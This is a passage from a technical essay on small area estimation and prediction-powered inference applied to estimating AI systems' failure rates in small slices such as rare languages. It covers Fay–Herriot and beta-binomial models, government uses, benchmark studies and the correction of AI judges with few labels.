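where $x_{ij}$ describes case $j$ in slice $i$. Battese, Harter and Fuller introduced the approach in 1988 to estimate how much land in each county grew corn and soybeans, as Corral, Molina and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines to Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping*, recount. The auxiliary data came from satellites, according to Ghosh, in *Small Area Estimation*. A survey could measure crops only in sampled pieces of land, but satellite images covered whole counties, so a regression fitted to the sampled land could predict the rest. An AI evaluator could do the same with the length and topic of every conversation in a log, having graded only some of them.

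A unit-level model can also provide estimates where an area-level model has no data to use. Fuglstad, Li and Wakefield (2021), in *The Two Cultures for Prevalence Mapping*, estimated measles vaccination rates in Nigeria from a survey of 1,389 clusters of households. Of the country's 774 local government areas, 144 had no observations, so they had no direct estimates to enter into a Fay–Herriot model. Unit-level models produced estimates for all 774. But these models need explicit terms for how the survey chose its clusters, whereas a direct estimate already reflects this through its weights. For Nigeria's 37 larger regions, where direct estimates were available, Fuglstad and colleagues found that standard unit-level mapping models gave misleadingly low uncertainty.

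For failure rates, both kinds of model have trouble near zero if they assume normal errors. The Fay–Herriot interval for M runs from −1.4% to 8.6%. A binomial hierarchical model avoids this by treating the number of failures $t_i$ among $n_i$ cases as a binomial count and giving the true rates a distribution confined to values between 0 and 1. Ashmead and Slud, in *Small Area Model Diagnostics and Validation*, compare two versions with Fay–Herriot. One gives the log odds of failure, $\log[\theta_i/(1-\theta_i)]$, a normal distribution. The other, the beta-binomial model, gives the rates a beta distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and precision $\tau$:

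$$t_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i,\theta_i), \qquad \theta_i \sim \text{Beta}\big(\tau\mu_i,\ \tau(1-\mu_i)\big).$$

The estimate is again a weighted average, with weight $n_i/(n_i+\tau)$ on the slice's own data. The precision $\tau$ acts like a number of imaginary earlier conversations. Matching a 5% average and a 3-point standard deviation requires a $\tau$ of about 52, with 2.6 failures among those 52 conversations. Adding L's 20 conversations and 3 failures gives 5.6 failures in 72, or 7.8%. The same calculation for M gives 2.6 failures in 72, or 3.6%.

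These estimates hardly differ from the Fay–Herriot ones, but the intervals are more sensible. L's interval runs from 2.8% to 15% and M's from 0.6% to 9%. If a launch requires an upper bound below 10%, M now qualifies, although it did not on its own 20 conversations alone.

### When the between-slice variance is itself uncertain

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the 5% average and the 3-point standard deviation from the same data. The standard deviation is much harder to estimate. A simple way to estimate its square is to subtract the sampling variance from the variance of the 20 direct estimates. In the example, the expected result is 32.75 − 23.75, or 9 squared points. But the variance of 20 noisy estimates is itself noisy. If the estimates were normally distributed, their variance would be below 23.75 about one time in five, making the result negative.

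The usual response is to set the between-slice variance to zero, since a variance can't be negative. Every language then receives the same estimate, however its own conversations turned out. Other values of the between-slice standard deviation give very different pictures of L:

| Between-slice standard deviation | Weight on own data | Estimate for L | 95% interval for L | Estimate for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
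| 0 points | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% to 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 point | 0.04 | 5.4% | 3.5% to 7.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 points | 0.27 | 7.7% | 2.7% to 12.8% | 3.6% |
| 6 points | 0.60 | 11.0% | 3.6% to 18.4% | 2.0% |

Twenty slices may be too few to show which row is right. Even with 36 cities and more than 5,000 people, Efron and Morris considered between-city variances from 0.0040 to 0.0372 plausible, a ninefold range.

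Empirical Bayes methods choose one row, usually the one that fits the data best, and proceed as if it were correct. The interval is then too narrow unless the analyst widens it, and at an estimate of zero it has no width at all. Full Bayes methods instead begin with a prior distribution over the possible values, update it with the data from all the slices, and average over the rows according to how plausible each remains. The variance for L then has two parts:

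$$\text{Var}(\theta_i \mid \text{data}) = E[\,g_iD_i \mid \text{data}\,] + \text{Var}(\hat\theta_i \mid \text{data}).$$

The simplest form of empirical Bayes leaves out the second part, the disagreement among the rows. If standard deviations of 1, 3 and 6 points were equally plausible, L's estimate would be about 8.1% with a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.6 points when the evaluator treats the standard deviation as known to be 3.

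Small area statisticians have traditionally favored empirical Bayes, according to Fuglstad and colleagues, because it doesn't require a prior for the between-slice variance and used to be easier to compute. With thousands of counties, the data largely determine the variance, so the choice between empirical and full Bayes matters little. With 20 languages, the full Bayes answer depends partly on the prior, but that is better than accepting a variance estimate of zero at face value. An evaluator can report results under several priors to show how much L's figure depends on them.

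### Poverty, unemployment and ballots

Governments rely on these models for decisions about large sums of money. The US Census Bureau uses a Fay–Herriot model to estimate poverty in each county. The program that produces these estimates is the only source of single-year income and poverty statistics for the country's 3,143 counties and 13,126 school districts (Census Bureau, 2026). More than $14 billion in federal funds depended on the estimates in 2013, according to Kawano and colleagues' paper on data thinning.

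The South Carolina Department of Education's *Release of 2024 Census Data for School Year 2026–27* (2026) explains that the federal government uses the model-based figures for 2024 to calculate school grants under Title I, which supports the education of children from low-income families. According to the Census Bureau's *2010–2024 Overview of School District Estimates*, the district figures draw on five years of survey responses, aggregated tax data and the county estimates. Every district, however small, needs an estimate before the grants can be paid.

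Canadian unemployment figures show how the weights vary in practice. Of the 140 cities in the *Two local diagnostics* study, 68 have fewer than 100 people in the country's Labour Force Survey, and for most of these the direct unemployment rate is too imprecise to publish. Another 17 have more than 1,000 people in the sample, and their direct rates are reliable. The study's simulation used a between-city standard deviation of about 0.9 points, chosen from real data. With that value, in a city with 6% unemployment, the direct rate would get about 1% of the weight if it came from a simple random sample of 10 people, 12% with a sample of 100, and 57% with a sample of 1,000.

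Small area models also help determine where American voters can get help in their own language. Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires language assistance in places with enough voting-age citizens who belong to a language minority and have limited English. According to the Census Bureau's *Section 203 Language Determinations*, the group must exceed either 5% of voting-age citizens or 10,000 people, and the share of those citizens with less than a fifth-grade education must be above the national rate. In December 2021, the Census Bureau (2021) listed three states and 331 counties and smaller jurisdictions that had to provide assistance.

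Many of these populations are tiny. Ashmead and Slud describe models for 68 language groups, 51 of them American Indian. An extension of the beta-binomial model divides voting-age people into four categories: noncitizens, citizens proficient in English, citizens with limited English who meet the schooling standard, and citizens with limited English who don't. It borrows information across jurisdictions within one language group and uses predictors such as education, age, the share born abroad and the average time in the United States. The model's precision grows with the square root of the sample size, because a constant precision fitted less well.

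Shrinkage has more serious effects when a decision depends on a threshold. A county whose direct estimate is 6% and whose shrunken estimate is 4.9% would fall below the 5% threshold, and its voters might wait five years for the next determination. In *Jurisdictions and Languages that Just Missed Coverage in 2021 Section 203 Determinations* (2022), Advancing Justice | AAJC urged places just below the threshold to start offering language help before the next round, scheduled for 2026.

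### Why statisticians accept the bias

The main argument for accepting bias is that doing so greatly reduces variance. In the example of 20 languages, shrinkage with the right weight has an average mean squared error of about 6.5 squared points, compared with 23 for the direct estimates and 9 for the constant estimate of 5%. The bias also gets smaller as a slice's own sample grows. Corral and colleagues point out that governments with limited budgets need local poverty figures to decide where to spend, and that national surveys are too small to provide them directly.

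This argument is about average error across languages, but people in L care about the error for L. An agency that divides money among thousands of counties can reasonably try to minimize its total error. But shrinkage makes it harder for an evaluator to find the one badly served language, because it moves extreme estimates toward the middle. In the example, the standard deviation is 3 points for the true rates, 5.7 for the direct estimates and only 1.6 for the shrunken estimates. A count of languages with failure rates above 10% would therefore tend to be too low if based on the shrunken estimates and too high if based on the direct ones.

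It is better to calculate the probability that each language's true failure rate exceeds the 10% limit. Under the beta-binomial model, this probability is about 22% for L, about 1% for M, and 7% for a language with no labels. L is a clear priority for more testing even though its estimated failure rate of 7.8% is below the limit.

Statisticians also limit the damage that shrinkage can do to a single slice. Efron and Morris capped how many standard errors shrinkage could move any estimate. One version kept 80% of the expected reduction in error while lowering the worst case for a single player from 4.6 times the direct estimate's expected error to about 1.5 times. It put Clemente at .351, close to his eventual .346. In this sample, however, the total error was somewhat larger with the cap than with full shrinkage. In the language example, a cap of one standard error would keep L at about 10.1%.

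Another safeguard, benchmarking, forces the slice estimates to add up to a reliable total. Suppose a much larger random sample puts the assistant's overall failure rate at 6%, but the estimates for the 20 languages, weighted by traffic, average 5%. The evaluator can multiply each estimate by 1.2, which raises L from 7.7% to 9.3% and M from 3.6% to 4.4%. This corrects an error the model makes in every language, but not an error in the differences between languages, because estimates that are too low for L and too high for M can still add up to the right total.

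Corral and colleagues add that agencies should check the model's assumptions against the data and publish a measure of precision with every estimate. Those affected by an estimate may also be able to challenge it on limited grounds. The Illinois State Board of Education tells school districts that they may challenge their 2024 poverty figures for certain non-statistical errors, such as a mistake in processing the data or a wrong district boundary. The grounds it lists do not include a district's belief that it is unlike the places from which the model borrowed information.

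## Tests of borrowing on AI systems

Shrinkage works for batting averages and infection rates, but an AI system's failures could follow different patterns. Researchers can check whether shrinkage works more easily for AI systems than statisticians can for counties. They take a large set of graded cases and treat each slice's rate in the full set as the truth. Then they draw a small random sample, estimate every slice's rate from it by several methods, and measure how far each estimate is from the truth. Four studies published between 2021 and 2024 used this design, and all found that borrowing usually gave more accurate estimates than using a slice's own labels alone.

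These tests measure only sampling error. The sample and the true values it is checked against come from the same data, so a method can do well on the tests and still be wrong about users who differ from the people in that data.

### From classifier scores to error rates

*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021), the first of the four studies, was about medical classifiers that give each patient a score and flag those above a threshold. A right-or-wrong grade discards much of the information in the score, because a patient just below the threshold counts the same as one far below it. The researchers therefore modeled the scores, using a regression that predicts a patient's score from age, sex, race, the true outcome and medical measurements such as blood pressure. They fit it to all patients, used it to simulate many scores for each group, and calculated the group's error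 rates from those scores. A group with few patients thus borrows information from patients who share its age band, sex or race.

The study's first test drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000 from a simulated population of 5 million people, built from US health survey statistics. The second drew samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. In all six versions of the simulation, at least one regression was more accurate on average than direct estimates, and accuracy improved most for small groups.

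In two versions of the simulation, however, the scores depended on particular combinations of age and race and of sex and weight. A regression with only a separate effect for each attribute then estimated AUC with much larger errors than the direct estimates had. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the regression on patients left out of the fitting. If a curve fitted only to a group's own scores predicts those patients better than the regression does, the evaluator should use the direct estimate. This check exposed the bad regression in the simulations, but a group of six patients provides very little data for it.

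Herlihy and colleagues modeled the error rates directly, so their method also works for systems that produce no score. It addresses the problem of combinations by including all of them. For the diabetes patients, the regression has a term for each sex, age band and category of race or ethnicity, and another for each of the 32 subgroups these make. With $y_i$ as the direct estimate for subgroup $i$, $D_i$ as its sampling variance and $x_i$ as its list of attributes, the method chooses the coefficients that minimize

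$$\sum_i \frac{(y_i-\beta_0-x_i^{\top}\beta)^2}{D_i} + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| .$$

The second sum penalizes large coefficients. If $\lambda$ is zero, the 32 subgroup terms fit the data perfectly and every estimate equals the direct one. If $\lambda$ is very large, all the coefficients except $\beta_0$ shrink to zero and every subgroup gets the same estimate. The evaluator picks a value between these extremes by testing how well each candidate predicts held-out cases. Because every subgroup has its own term, its estimate can still reach the true rate as more of its cases are labeled, even if that rate differs from what age, sex and race would separately suggest.

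Herlihy and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from them. They then used the samples to estimate six measures of performance, including the share of returning patients that the model missed. Their regression, the James–Stein rule and a simple empirical Bayes method were all much more accurate than direct estimates, especially in subgroups of 25 or fewer. These three methods differed little in accuracy, so for these data, borrowing mattered more than which of the three formulas was used. Miller and colleagues' method was less accurate than all three.

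The full-data error rates that this test treats as the truth are themselves uncertain for the rarest patients. A subgroup with 6 cases in a sample of 5,000 has only about 89 in the full data. If the model's error rate for those 89 is 20%, that rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points as an estimate for similar future patients.

Herlihy and colleagues also analyzed the word error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. The true rates are unknown, so the results can't show which method is more accurate, but they show that the amount of borrowing depends on how the evaluator counts cases. When the analysis treated the recordings as independent, the regression moved the direct estimates only a little. When it first averaged each speaker's recordings, the sampling variances were larger and the estimates moved further toward the mean.

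Counting speakers instead of recordings also changed the conclusions. The tests that counted recordings found that race and sex in combination had an effect beyond their separate ones, but there was not enough evidence for this when speakers were counted. An evaluator who overlooks clustering will trust small slices too much and borrow too little from other slices.

### Language models tested topic by topic

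Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They tested four small models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as medicine, mathematics and common sense. The slices were the topics or tasks within each set. Where a set had none, an algorithm grouped similar questions. The researchers drew 1,000 samples from each set, and the smallest topics typically had about 10 questions per sample. They treated a model's accuracy on the full set as the truth.

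They compared three estimates of a model's accuracy on a topic. The first was the direct estimate. The second was the prediction of a regression based on the question text, indicators for the model and task, and confidence scores computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. The third was an empirical Bayes estimate, which combines the other two with the same weights as the Fay–Herriot model. On average, the empirical Bayes estimate's mean squared error was 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than the regression's.

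In another experiment, every slice had the same number of labels. The table shows each method's mean squared error as a multiple of the direct estimate's, using the median across the question sets. The last column converts the empirical Bayes result into labels. This works because a direct estimate's mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels.

| Labels per slice | Error of regression alone | Error of empirical Bayes | Labels a direct estimate would need to match empirical Bayes |
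|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | about 12 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 | about 24 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 | about 58 |

These gains are far smaller than in the example of language L, where borrowing made 20 labels as informative as 73. Much of the gap arises because the topics' true rates were evidently much harder to predict than those of the hypothetical languages, so data from other topics helped less. In the example, the true rates had a standard deviation of only 0.6 standard errors. With ideal weights, an error ratio of 0.84 would mean that the topics' true rates typically lie about 2.3 standard errors from the regression's predictions.

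Borrowing made estimates worse in one case, on tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The tasks used here required the model to write an answer that exactly matched the reference. The direct estimate was typically off by about 3.2 percentage points (mean squared error 0.0010), empirical Bayes by about 4 points (0.0016), and the regression alone by about 14 points. Most BIG-bench slices are large, so the direct estimates were already precise and the regression could do little to improve them.

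In theory, empirical Bayes should still have matched the direct estimate by giving the regression almost no weight. Its higher error suggests that the estimated weights were poor, or that the regression was especially inaccurate for the slices that relied on it most. On two other sets of written answers, empirical Bayes reduced squared error relative to direct estimates, by about a fifth on TriviaQA and by more than half on SQuAD2.0.

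### Learning from other customers' tests

All of these methods borrow from other slices in the same evaluation. But several companies may buy the same AI system, and each may test it on its own users. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that lets these companies borrow from one another. If one bank has few older women among its test cases, other companies' results for older women are evidence about how the system performs for the bank's. The companies don't need to share individual records, because the method uses only each group's average, its number of cases and an estimate of the variance.

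The method starts with a model of how groups differ. For groups defined by sex $s$ and age $a$, the true rate is

$$\theta_{sa} = m_{sa} + \tau_0 z + \tau_1 z_s + \tau_2 z_a + \tau_3 z_{sa},$$

where $m_{sa}$ is a default value and each $z$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The draw $z$ shifts all groups together, $z_s$ shifts everyone of one sex, $z_a$ everyone in one age band, and $z_{sa}$ a single combination. The $\tau$ values determine how large these shifts usually are, and therefore how much each group borrows from which others. When several customers contribute results, the method estimates the default values from all of them. A customer with few cases gets estimates close to that shared pattern.

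To choose the $\tau$ values, Khodak and colleagues use a result that Stein published in 1981, known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate. It estimates a method's squared error without the true rates. The example of 20 languages shows how this is possible. Suppose the evaluator moves every direct estimate toward 5% and keeps a weight $g$ on the language's own data. Let $S$ be the average squared distance of the direct estimates from 5%, and $D$ their sampling variance. The estimated error per language is

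$$(1-g)^2S - D + 2gD .$$

Every term is observable or known. In the example, $D$ is 23.75 squared points and $S$ is 32.75 on average. Setting $g$ to 1 gives 23.75, the error of the direct estimate, and setting it to 0 gives 9, the error of estimating 5% for every language. The minimum is about 6.5, at a weight of 0.275, the same weight L received earlier. The earlier calculation required the between-slice standard deviation, but this one uses the scatter of the direct estimates. With only 20 languages, $S$ is noisy, so the weight is too.

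In their largest test, Khodak and colleagues trained a model on California census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then estimated its error rates for groups defined by race, sex and age in each of 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, the method's average error was typically half that of the direct estimates, but it was larger in 2 of the 50 places.

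A second test divided recordings for a speech recognition system into 20 sets that represented different customers. In every set, pooled estimates had an average error 2 to 3.5 times smaller than direct estimates. Halving the error of a direct estimate would take about four times as many labels. Pooling with even one other customer's data was better than using a single customer's data.

The scoring left out any group with fewer than 40 cases in the full data, because its true rate would have been too uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues likewise dropped topics with too few questions when they gave every slice the same number of labels. Most of the small slices in such tests are therefore larger slices with some of their data hidden. A group that is rare in the world may be unusual in ways that a small sample of a common group is not.

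### Where the gains came from

Small slices gained the most in nearly every test, as the theory predicts. But a slice also needs good predictors, and the useful ones were not always those an evaluator might expect. When Fogliato and colleagues removed groups of predictors one at a time, the estimates lost the most accuracy without the indicators for each model and the models' confidence scores. Removing the text of the questions or the indicators for tasks made little difference. The regression had mostly captured each model's overall accuracy, and it predicted similar accuracy for that model on every topic. This resembles moving the estimate for L toward the average of all languages without using any information about L.

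Such a prediction is useful only if the topics are similar. In Fogliato and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, accuracy on handwritten digits differed greatly between slices, and the regression alone did much worse than direct estimates. Because the regression fit poorly, the empirical Bayes estimates stayed close to the direct ones and were about as accurate. In their test on captions for 5,000 photographs, the groups of photographs were similar, and empirical Bayes reduced squared error by 80%.

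The regression alone was more accurate than empirical Bayes in two data sets with fewer than 10 subgroups, perhaps because so few subgroups give a poor estimate of the variance between them.

Khodak and colleagues found that, for groups defined by several attributes, most of the benefit came from adding separate effects for race, sex and age, which improved the estimates substantially. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse when the model used only one state's data, and no better when it also used other states' data. The model always included a term for each full combination of attributes, so the estimate for an unusual group could still differ from what the other effects predicted. Such differences are hard to detect with few labels, and Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage could make a system look fairer than it is.

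### Intervals that are right on average

Borrowing also narrows intervals, but the narrower intervals offer a weaker guarantee. Fogliato and colleagues' empirical Bayes intervals were on average 20% narrower than direct ones, and on most question sets they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. They are designed for average coverage. With $k$ slices and an interval $I_i$ for each,

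$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(\theta_i\in I_i)\ge 0.95 .$$

With 20 languages, a procedure that always covers 19 of them and never covers L meets this standard exactly, but an evaluator who wants to know whether L is safe would get a wrong interval every time. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise against minimizing average error when only a few slices are of interest. The exact interval from L's own conversations avoids this problem.

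Borrowing doesn't guarantee average coverage either. On the hospital data, Miller and colleagues' 95% intervals for AUC contained the true value 83% to 89% of the time with their richer regressions, but only about 20% of the time with a regression that used only demographic attributes and the outcome. The direct intervals contained it 95% of the time. For the share of flagged patients who returned to hospital, the direct intervals' coverage was only 53%, compared with 64% to 72% for the richer regressions.

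Herlihy and colleagues handled this problem more carefully, because their estimates are biased by design and an ordinary interval would be too narrow. Their method refits the regression to many resampled data sets and reduces the penalty on the terms it has selected. Coverage was close to the nominal level, and the intervals were up to 20% narrower than the direct ones. But they also averaged coverage over all 32 subgroups, so the result does not guarantee good coverage for any particular subgroup.

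### Models, domains, questions and repeats

Government evaluators have since adopted models of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with few data points, including fewer than 20. The institute has also proposed related Bayesian models that assess AI graders while using their grades. In the United States, Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Mixed models combine fixed effects with effects drawn from a common distribution.

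These models divide the variation in test results into levels. Suppose that system $m$ attempts question $q$ in domain $d$ several times, and that it fails each time with probability $p_{mdq}$. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{mdq}}{1-p_{mdq}} = \mu + a_m + b_{md} + c_q ,$$

where $a_m$, $b_{md}$ and $c_q$ each have a normal distribution with its own standard deviation.

| Level | What it represents | Effect of having few data |
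|---|---|---|
| Model, $a_m$ | How often one AI system fails compared with the others | Its rate moves toward that of the other systems |
| Domain, $b_{md}$ | A system's particular strength or weakness in one area, such as coding or a language | Its rate in that area moves toward its own overall rate |
| Question, $c_q$ | How hard one question is | Its difficulty moves toward the average |
| Repeat | Chance differences between a system's answers to the same question | One run may misrepresent how often the system fails that question |

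HiBayES can add a level for subdomains, such as two different coding benchmarks. The levels matter because the information in 20 runs depends on how they are spread across tasks. In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, four language models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants. Runs were expensive, so most of the evaluation was limited to ten repeats per task. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. Ten repeats of such a task provide little more information about other tasks than one run does.

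This is the same clustering problem, with tasks in place of users. If differences between tasks account for 80% of the variance, two tasks attempted ten times each give as much information as about 2.4 independent runs, but a statistical model without a task level would treat them as 20 independent runs. Luettgau and colleagues found that a statistical model in which each task had its own success probability would predict new GAIA results better than one without that variation.

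The examples in the HiBayES paper do not test the claim that the method works with fewer than 20 data points. None compares its estimates with a known truth, and the coding and reasoning benchmarks have between 257 and 3,498 questions each. With this much data, the prior distribution has little effect. In one example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log odds, which is only about half a percentage point around a failure rate of 5%. The data easily outweighed this prior, and the model estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning.

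With 20 languages and 20 conversations in each, the same prior would largely determine the answer. That prior almost rules out the 3-point standard deviation in the example. With a standard deviation of half a point, L's own conversations would get about 1% of the weight, and its estimate would fall from 15% to 5.1%. Luettgau and colleagues advise evaluators to simulate results from a prior before using it, and that step is essential for small slices.

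Their rule for comparing results treats two systems as equivalent if the narrower interval lies within the wider one. Applied to slices, the rule would make a language with less data more likely to count as equivalent to another. L's interval under the beta-binomial model runs from 2.8% to 15%. A language with 2,000 conversations and a 5% failure rate has an interval from about 4% to 6%, which lies inside L's. The two languages would count as equivalent, although L might fail nearly three times as often. A sounder test would require the whole interval for the difference between the languages' failure rates to lie within a margin set in advance.

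Keller and colleagues tested their mixed models in simulations, where the true values were known. The models correctly estimated generalized accuracy (accuracy on all similar questions), with narrower intervals than simple averages. NIST notes that this gain in precision depends on additional assumptions and a well-specified model.

The mixed models also provide evidence about which predictors are worth using. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models. But the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so a regression that borrowed across questions with the same label would gain little.

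Separating the levels can also guide the collection of new data. The language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables and one about logical arguments. On the table task, accuracy varied more from question to question, but the models answered each question more consistently. An evaluator would learn more about the table task from new questions than from repeats. For the logical arguments, rerunning the existing questions would remove a larger part of the uncertainty.

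## Third view: stretch a few labels with cheap predictions

An evaluator with 20 graded conversations in language L may have 2,000 more that nobody has graded. A direct estimate ignores the ungraded ones, but a language model can cheaply judge whether the assistant failed in each. Kawano and colleagues had a small model score all 68,371 responses in the PRISM collection for about six dollars. In the third view, the evaluator collects these cheap grades for every case and uses the few trusted labels to correct them.

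The correction is necessary even when the judge seems excellent. Researchers often compare a judge with a few human graders, report high agreement, and then analyze its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated comparisons between conditions that did not differ. With ratings on a five-point scale, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level usually described as almost perfect. For most measures of agreement, false findings fell to the expected rate only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because an accurate judge adds little noise, so a test on many scores can detect a slight bias that looks like a real difference.

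### Correcting an AI judge

The standard method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), starts by averaging the judge's grades over all conversations in the slice. The evaluator then measures the judge's mean error on the labeled conversations and subtracts it. If $f_{ij}$ is the judge's grade for case $j$ in slice $i$, with 1 for a failure, and $S_i$ is the random sample of $n_i$ labeled cases, the estimate is

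$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} f_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in S_i}\,(f_{ij}-y_{ij}).$$

Suppose the judge flags 240 of L's 2,000 conversations, or 12%. The 20 labeled conversations contain three real failures. The judge flags four of the 20, catching two of the failures and missing the third. Its rate on the labeled conversations is 20% and the true rate is 15%, so its mean error is 5 points. Subtracting that from 12% gives a PPI estimate of 7%.

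The same arithmetic can also be read as a correction to the direct estimate of 15%. The judge flags 20% of the labeled conversations but only 12% of all conversations, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more than its share of failures. PPI therefore lowers the direct estimate by 8 points. Over repeated random samples, these adjustments average zero, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is.

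An adjustment of the full 8 points relies heavily on a judge that was wrong about 3 of the 20 cases. The tuned version of the method, often called PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a slope $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_i(\lambda) = \bar y_i + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,\text{all}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{labeled}}\big), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(y,f)}{\text{Var}(f)} .$$

The bars are averages, and $\lambda^*$ is the slope that gives the smallest variance. A slope of 0 gives the direct estimate and a slope of 1 gives plain PPI. The best slope estimated from L's 20 labels is about 0.44, which lowers the direct estimate of 15% by 3.5 points to 11.5%. From the same labels, the standard error is 8.0 points for the direct estimate, 8.6 for plain PPI and 7.0 for the tuned version. Plain PPI has a smaller variance than the direct estimate only if the best slope is above one half.

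The name comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), but the formulas are much older. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that plain PPI for an average is identical to the difference estimator that survey statisticians described in 1976, and that the tuned version is their generalized regression estimator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) equates the same estimators and also describes the adjustment as a control variate, a correlated quantity used to cancel noise.

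The older literature shows that the guarantee comes from choosing at random which cases to label. The quality of the judge affects only the precision. If graders mostly see conversations that drew complaints, the PPI estimate will have the same bias, as Kawano and colleagues point out when discussing their PRISM experiment. Mozer recommends survey statisticians' rule of labeling more cases where the judge's errors vary most.

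### How many labels a judge is worth

The benefit depends on the correlation $r$ between the judge's grades and the trusted labels within the slice. With the best slope and a large supply of ungraded cases, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_i) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(y)}{n_i}\,(1-r^2),$$

so $n$ labels with a judge are worth $n/(1-r^2)$ labels without one. The table applies this to 20 labels and a true failure rate of 5%.

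| Correlation between judge and labels | What 20 labels are worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.9 points |
| 0.4 | 24 | 4.5 points |
| 0.6 | 31 | 3.9 points |
| 0.8 | 56 | 2.9 points |
| 0.9 | 105 | 2.1 points |

A mediocre judge therefore helps very little. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when $r^2$ is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and too poor to use when $r^2$ is below 0.2. In the earlier example, borrowing from the other 19 languages made L's 20 labels as informative as 73. A judge would need a correlation of 0.85 to do as well, though its estimate would not depend on L resembling the other languages.

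High correlations are hard to reach when failures are rare. For example, a judge might catch 80% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of good responses. If 5% of responses are failures, the judge is right about 94% of the time, but its correlation with the labels is only 0.58, so 20 labels combined with its predictions are as informative as 30 labels alone. If 1% are failures, the judge is right slightly more often, but most of its flags are false alarms. The correlation falls to 0.32, and the 20 labels are then only as informative as 22.

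A rare language may also be short of ungraded conversations. When the target is future conversations and the evaluator has only $N$ to draw on, including the $n$ labeled ones, Arawjo gives the worth of the labels as

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2(1-n/N)} .$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and 50 conversations in all, 20 labels give the precision of about 32 instead of 56. For the six Hispanic women over 80 in the hospital records, all of whom already have labels, the formula gives six. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues found that plain PPI can be less precise than direct estimation when there are few unlabeled cases. In a protein study with a reduced supply of unlabeled cases, PPI needed 869 labels to reach a conclusion that direct estimation reached with 652.

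### Why the correction fails where labels are fewest

The correction is an average over the labeled cases, so with 20 labels, one surprising case changes the judge's measured mean error by 5 points, however many conversations the judge has graded. An inaccurate judge then makes the estimate worse than one from the labels alone. When Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues replaced the prediction model in a study of deforestation with a cruder one, plain PPI needed 40 labels to detect an effect that direct estimation detected with 35. According to Arawjo, *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) found that PPI performs poorly with very few labels and is sometimes worse than direct estimation. Partly for this reason, Arawjo's software also applies its 15-case minimum to the labels in PPI.

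Tuning limits the damage, but the evaluator has to estimate the slope from the same few labels. Language M is the extreme case, because its 20 labels contain no failures and so have no covariance with the judge's verdicts. The estimated slope is therefore zero, and tuning returns the direct estimate with its zero-width interval. Plain PPI can do worse. If the judge flags none of the 20 labeled conversations but 4% of all conversations in M, it appears to have made no errors, and the method returns 4% with a misleadingly narrow interval. But 20 conversations without a failure provide no evidence about how many failures the judge misses. For M, the exact interval from the labels alone is still safer to report.

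Judges will probably also be worst in rare languages, because they are language models too, and models did much worse in languages with little web text on the grammar test by Chen and Jumelet. A judge would then help most in English, where labels are easiest to get. If its correlation with the labels is 0.8 in English and 0.4 in L, adding its predictions makes 20 English labels as informative as 56 labels alone, but makes 20 labels in L only as informative as 24.

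A tempting remedy is to measure the judge's mean error on labels from all languages together and apply that one correction everywhere. Mozer shows what goes wrong, using the two arms of an experiment as the example. The same algebra applies to slices. Let $\delta_i$ be the average of $y-f$ in slice $i$ and $\bar\delta$ its average over all the labels. A shared correction gives an estimate with

$$\text{bias}_i = \bar\delta - \delta_i .$$

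If the judge's failure rates are 1 point too low on average and 6 points too low in L, the corrected estimate for L will be 5 points too low. More labels from other languages will not reduce this error. Mozer recommends correcting each group separately and routinely comparing the judge's errors across groups. Companies also update their models without notice, so the judge that scored the labeled cases may not be the one that scores the rest. An evaluator should run the same version on both.

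### Learning a judge's errors from other slices

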